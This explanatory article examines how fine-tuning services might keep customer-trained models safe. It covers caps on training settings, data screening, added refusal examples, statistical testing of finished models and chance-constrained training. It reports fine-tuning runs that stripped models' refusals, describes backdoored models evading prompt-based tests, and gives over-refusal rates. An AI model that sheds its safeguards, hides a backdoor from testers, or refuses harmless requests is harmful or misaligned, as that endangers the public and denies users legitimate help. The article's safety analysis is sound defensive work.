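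Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether each model can be deployed. This helps protect customers' privacy, but it discards the measurements that a dose–response curve needs. OpenAI launched its service in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. Test scores from even 1% of those models, published with their training settings, could supply the missing uncertainty factor for customers' datasets.

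### A file that passed and then failed

One developer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, settings and seed, and it failed too. The reply in the forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, didn't explain what had gone wrong, but said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. It added that new jobs should work, but developers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected ones.

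It does suggest a fault in OpenAI's system rather than in the developer's data. But chance can also reverse a verdict when a model is close to the pass mark. Suppose a category has 100 prompts, the service allows five harmful replies, and the model's true rate is 4%. The model would fail 21% of the time, so two tests of it would disagree about one time in three. Testing many categories adds to the problem. A model with a 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories has a 12% chance of failing at least one. (These calculations and the others in this section are new unless a source is named for them.)

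A service could catch such faults by keeping a few finished models with known results and retesting them whenever it changes the test.

### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning in three stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it announced the plan and stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. After 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job.

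Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most customers will be soon. On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned copies on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December, gives the same date. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the resulting model for about eight days.

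OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, and neither does the part of its email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer guessed that the company was short of computing power. The software company Tessl suggested that customers need fine-tuning less as general models improve. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI found its safety checks inadequate.

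Other large services still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* gives instructions for starting jobs. *Together Post-Training* explains that Together AI, the service Kaplan used, trains open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi for its customers. Such services could limit the training settings, the training data, or the behaviour of the finished model.

### Caps on steps or learning rate

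The easiest limit to enforce is a cap on the training settings, and some customers may lose little performance under it. GPT-4o kept nearly all its performance on the insecure-code task at 3% of the default learning rate. But that task was easy for GPT-4o, and a customer with a harder task could lose much more. The six-step limit from the early-stopping experiments would also have left some models only partly trained.

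In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained for 936 steps on each of three harmless tasks: completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Mistral-7B's score on the coding task rose from about 10 to 54. They didn't try shorter runs, so we don't know how much of this gain a cap on steps would have prevented.

A cap on steps also does little to limit training unless the batch size is fixed. The sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* uses ten epochs and a batch size of 1. With the smallest file OpenAI accepts, ten examples, those settings give 100 steps. Six steps at a batch size of 1 would cover six examples, compared with 768 at the batch size of 128 used in the insecure-code experiments.

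A cap on examples and epochs can't separate harmless fine-tuning jobs from damaging ones, because both can use the same settings. In the 2023 epoch series, training on ten examples for ten epochs removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals. The researchers had written those examples to do this, but a cap would have to allow or block both their job and one that trained on a customer's ten product descriptions for ten epochs.

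OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each epoch but keeps only the last three. After a ten-epoch job, a customer who finds that the model no longer refuses harmful requests can't go back to any of the first seven copies. Keeping every copy would let the service find the latest one that passes its safety test.

Repeated jobs are harder to cap. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, so a cap would have to cover the whole chain of jobs. Even then, the total dose predicts the result poorly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B on their three tasks in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. They measured the harmful-response rate on 240 HarmBench requests with a classifier built for that benchmark. The rate started at 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order, although all six runs used the same 15,000 examples.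 Training on science questions first raised the rate to only 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with science questions finished at an average of 47.7%.

### Screening the data

Screening works best against accidents, such as a few abusive messages left in a file of customer-service conversations. It costs the provider little and happens before anyone pays for training. But some data pass screening and still erode safety.

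Screening also blocks some honest customers. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked the rejected file with OpenAI's moderation model, set to be extremely sensitive, and found nothing. The file worked with GPT-3.5 but not with any of the GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 models the developer tried.

A cautious limit on the number of harmful examples leads to an outright ban, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the screening program wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000. A file of 1,000 harmless examples would then have a 37% chance of passing, and a file of 10,000 would have almost no chance. A service could avoid this by allowing a fixed share of flagged examples, but it would then let more harmful examples through in larger files.

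The service could instead remove the flagged examples and train on the rest. A customer with 10,000 clean examples would lose about ten of them. This would rarely matter, and the customer could ask for a review if it did.

### Adding safety examples

A service can also mix its own safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into every customer's data. The 2023 experiments tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on 100 harmful examples mixed with safety examples. The table uses the same 330 prompts and strict scoring as before.

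| Safety examples added | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

The first ten safety examples lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, the next 40 by 46, and the last 50 by 3. Even with as many safety examples as harmful ones, the extra risk was 22%, more than twice the usual benchmark response. In the epoch series, adding ten safety examples to the ten training examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. A provider doesn't know how many harmful examples a file contains, so it would have to add enough safety examples for the worst case.

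Adding more safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, which these experiments didn't measure. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 extra examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They then counted needless refusals on 500 harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

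They also tried using the 500 examples for distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gave to each word, instead of learning the supplied answers. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral, harmful responses | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama, harmful responses | Llama, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
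| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful responses, but they made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, its refusals rose from 5% to 28%. A hospital or a security firm, whose ordinary questions often sound dangerous, might find such a model useless. The customer might not notice the problem in its own tests, because Mistral's final score on the coding task was between 53 and 54 with every method.

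The mix of harmful and harmless requests can be adjusted. When the 500 examples contained equal numbers of each, Mistral's needless refusals were 11 to 15 points lower and its harmful responses 1 to 6 points higher in the two task orders tested. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 examples, so their results don't show whether 50 would have given most of the protection with fewer needless refusals. A provider could find out by varying the number, which would produce a dose–response curve for protection.

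### Testing the finished model

By testing the finished model, a provider can set a limit on the response, whatever data and settings produced that model. This also removes most of the need for uncertainty factors, because the provider tests the same model that the customer will use. The remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between test prompts and real requests.

The test has to be large enough to support the limit. If a model answers a share p of harmful requests harmfully, the chance that it gives no harmful replies to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

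p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 330 prompts produces a harmful reply, the test shows that the rate of harmful replies is below about 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful replies. A test that allows a few harmful replies needs more prompts to support the same claim.

| Harmful replies allowed | Prompts to show a rate below 1% | Prompts to show a rate below 0.1% |
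|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

A test that allows no harmful replies can fail models that are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass the 3,000-prompt test only 22% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1.8% of the 2023 prompts harmfully before any fine-tuning, and a model with that true rate would get through 330 prompts without a harmful reply about one time in 400. The provider should therefore choose a test that acceptable models will usually pass and unacceptable ones will usually fail.

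These limits apply only to requests like those in the test. If the test prompts are all short and direct, a clean result is not evidence that the model is safe in long conversations.

### When an average hides the worst cases

A low overall rate of harmful replies can hide a high rate in one category. Suppose a test has 100 prompts in each of 13 categories and the model gives 26 harmful replies, all about self-harm. The overall rate is 2%, but the rate for self-harm is 26%. OpenAI's separate pass marks for each category would catch this if they were strict enough.

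Testing each category properly takes many more prompts. The 330 prompts from 2023 include only 30 in each category, so even if none of the 30 drew a harmful reply, the true rate in that category could plausibly be as high as 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% in each of OpenAI's 13 categories would take about 39,000 prompts. At an assumed 500 tokens per reply and $1 per million tokens, generating the replies would cost about $20, not counting the cost of judging them. The Canadian researchers paid about the same amount to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once.

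Even a category can hide a small group of prompts on which the model has become much worse. *Beyond Average Safety*, from September 2026, deals with this during training by limiting the share of individual safety examples that deteriorate too far. The method compares the model with a reference model on prompts paired with safe answers. Deterioration is the fall in the log-probability of the safe answer, and the limit is:

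share of examples with deterioration above τ ≤ α

This is called a chance constraint. In the main experiments τ was 0.1 and α was 5%. A limit of 0.1 on the average deterioration would be much weaker. If the other examples stayed the same, 5% could deteriorate by 2.0, which would make a safe answer to each of them about seven times less probable.

Training can't use this share directly, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. The method replaces it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller, the average of:

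max(1 + 10 × (deterioration − τ), 0)

If this average stays below α, so does the share of badly affected examples. At each step, the training program updates the weights as usual if the update respects the limit. Otherwise, it moves them in the nearest direction that does.

With τ at 0.1, the formula reduces to ten times the deterioration, with improvements counted as zero, so improvements on easy prompts can't cancel out losses on hard ones. The method then keeps the average of these deteriorations below 0.005. The paper also describes an exponential version, which gives the worst examples far more weight.

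The researchers fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, up to half of them harmful. On a task of classifying the sentiment of short texts, Qwen3.5-4B's harmful-response rate was 35% before fine-tuning. When half the examples were harmful, the rate was 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34% with the constraint. With the constraint, the rate stayed between 31% and 34% as the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, so the dose–response curve was nearly flat.

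The constraint reduced performance much more on school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-4B solved 27% of them after training with the constraint, compared with 63% after ordinary training. Each training step also took about twice as long. A fine-tuning service could impose the method on every job, because its customers don't control the training program. The service would still need to test the finished model, since the constraint covers only the probabilities of fixed answers to a fixed set of prompts.

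### Who chooses the limit, and measured from where?

A provider can use statistics to calculate how many prompts it needs to show that a model's rate of harmful replies is below 0.1%, but not to decide whether 0.1% is acceptable. OpenAI and Microsoft currently make that decision themselves. They earn money from customers whose models pass the checks, while the people a harmful reply might injure have no say.

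*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits through deliberation among many groups, with a safety margin and comparison with an appropriate base case. The report concerns severe risks from the most advanced models, but its advice would also suit fine-tuning. A provider could publish a proposed pass mark for each category and have outside experts and affected groups review it. The pass mark for sexual content involving minors should be much stricter than the one for poor advice.

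Publishing the pass marks might help someone train a model that only just passes. But OpenAI already tells customers which categories their models failed, so keeping the marks secret gives limited protection. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the marks are reasonable.

The choice of base case greatly affects which models pass. Measuring extra risk from the original model holds customers responsible only for what their training changed, but it accepts the original's faults. Mistral-7B answered 52.1% of HarmBench requests harmfully before any fine-tuning, so a limit of 10% extra risk would allow 56.9%. A 10% limit measured from zero would reject the original model. Distillation also preserves the original's faults. It kept Mistral's rate of harmful answers close to its high starting level, and Llama continued to refuse difficult harmless requests about as often as before.

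The original model also needs a clear definition. In the chance-constraint experiments, the researchers first gave each model some safety training and used the result as the reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the harmful-response rate from 55% to 79%. The method then kept the rate at about 78%, which met its goal but was still higher than the rate of the model Meta had released.

If each fine-tuning job is allowed to add 10% extra risk to the model it starts from, three jobs in a row can add 27%. The provider should therefore always compare the fine-tuned model with the one it first offered.

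A provider could use both an absolute limit and a comparison with the original model. The limit would protect the public, and the comparison would show whether a failure came from the customer's training or was already present in the provider's model.

### One possible policy

The following policy is for a service that hosts its own models and keeps the weights private. The figures are illustrative, and the provider would have to replace them with results for its own models.

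By default, a service could let customers fine-tune only with LoRA, on 50 to 1,000 examples for up to three epochs, with a fixed batch size and a learning rate well below the usual default. The minimum follows OpenAI's advice to start with 50 good examples. Further training of the same model would count towards the same totals. These limits are meant to make failed tests rare. They can't guarantee safety, because a dataset within them could still contain a few harmful examples.

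To choose the top of the range, the provider reruns 59 randomly chosen past jobs at the highest settings it is considering. If all 59 resulting models pass the safety test, the provider can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar jobs would pass at those settings.

The range would be unfair to honest customers with difficult tasks. A firm teaching a model a rare language, for example, may need 100,000 examples. A service can also learn little from past jobs about customers who stayed away because the limits were too low.

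**Screening.** The service removes flagged examples, tells the customer which ones they were, and trains on the rest. This requires the provider to inspect private data, which some customers, such as law firms, may not be able to allow.

The provider tests every finished model with 300 prompts in each of the 13 categories and allows at most one harmful reply per category. Passing a category would show that its rate of harmful replies is below 2%. But a good model, with a true rate of 0.1% in every category, would still fail at least one category 39% of the time. The provider therefore retests any failed category with 1,000 new prompts and allows up to 12 harmful replies. A category with a true rate of 2% would pass this two-stage test only about 5% of the time.

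If the original model can't pass, the provider must repair it before offering it for fine-tuning. The test also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and limits how many of these the model may refuse, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Other parts of the test cover questions about deception, hostile system prompts and prompts that resemble the customer's data. If a model fails, the provider can train it again with a lower learning rate or some safety examples, then retest it. This avoids adding safety examples to models that don't need them.

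No practical test covers every condition under which a model might misbehave. For example, a backdoored model can refuse every harmful request until its trigger appears, so testing it with more prompts that lack the trigger would only make the provider more confident, wrongly, that the model is safe.

A provider could let customers apply for a review if they need a larger dose or if their legitimate work fails the test. OpenAI already has a special access programme that gives some life-science organisations a less restricted version of its services. Approval would cover a named organisation, one purpose and a stated range of settings, and the provider would monitor how the customer uses the model. OpenAI already classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. It warns organisations that repeatedly make high-risk requests and withdraws their access if the requests continue, usually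 after seven days.

The exceptions would include many of the riskiest jobs, and reviewers would have to judge those jobs largely on what applicants say. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. A rejected customer could also train an open-weight model on the same data without any of these checks.
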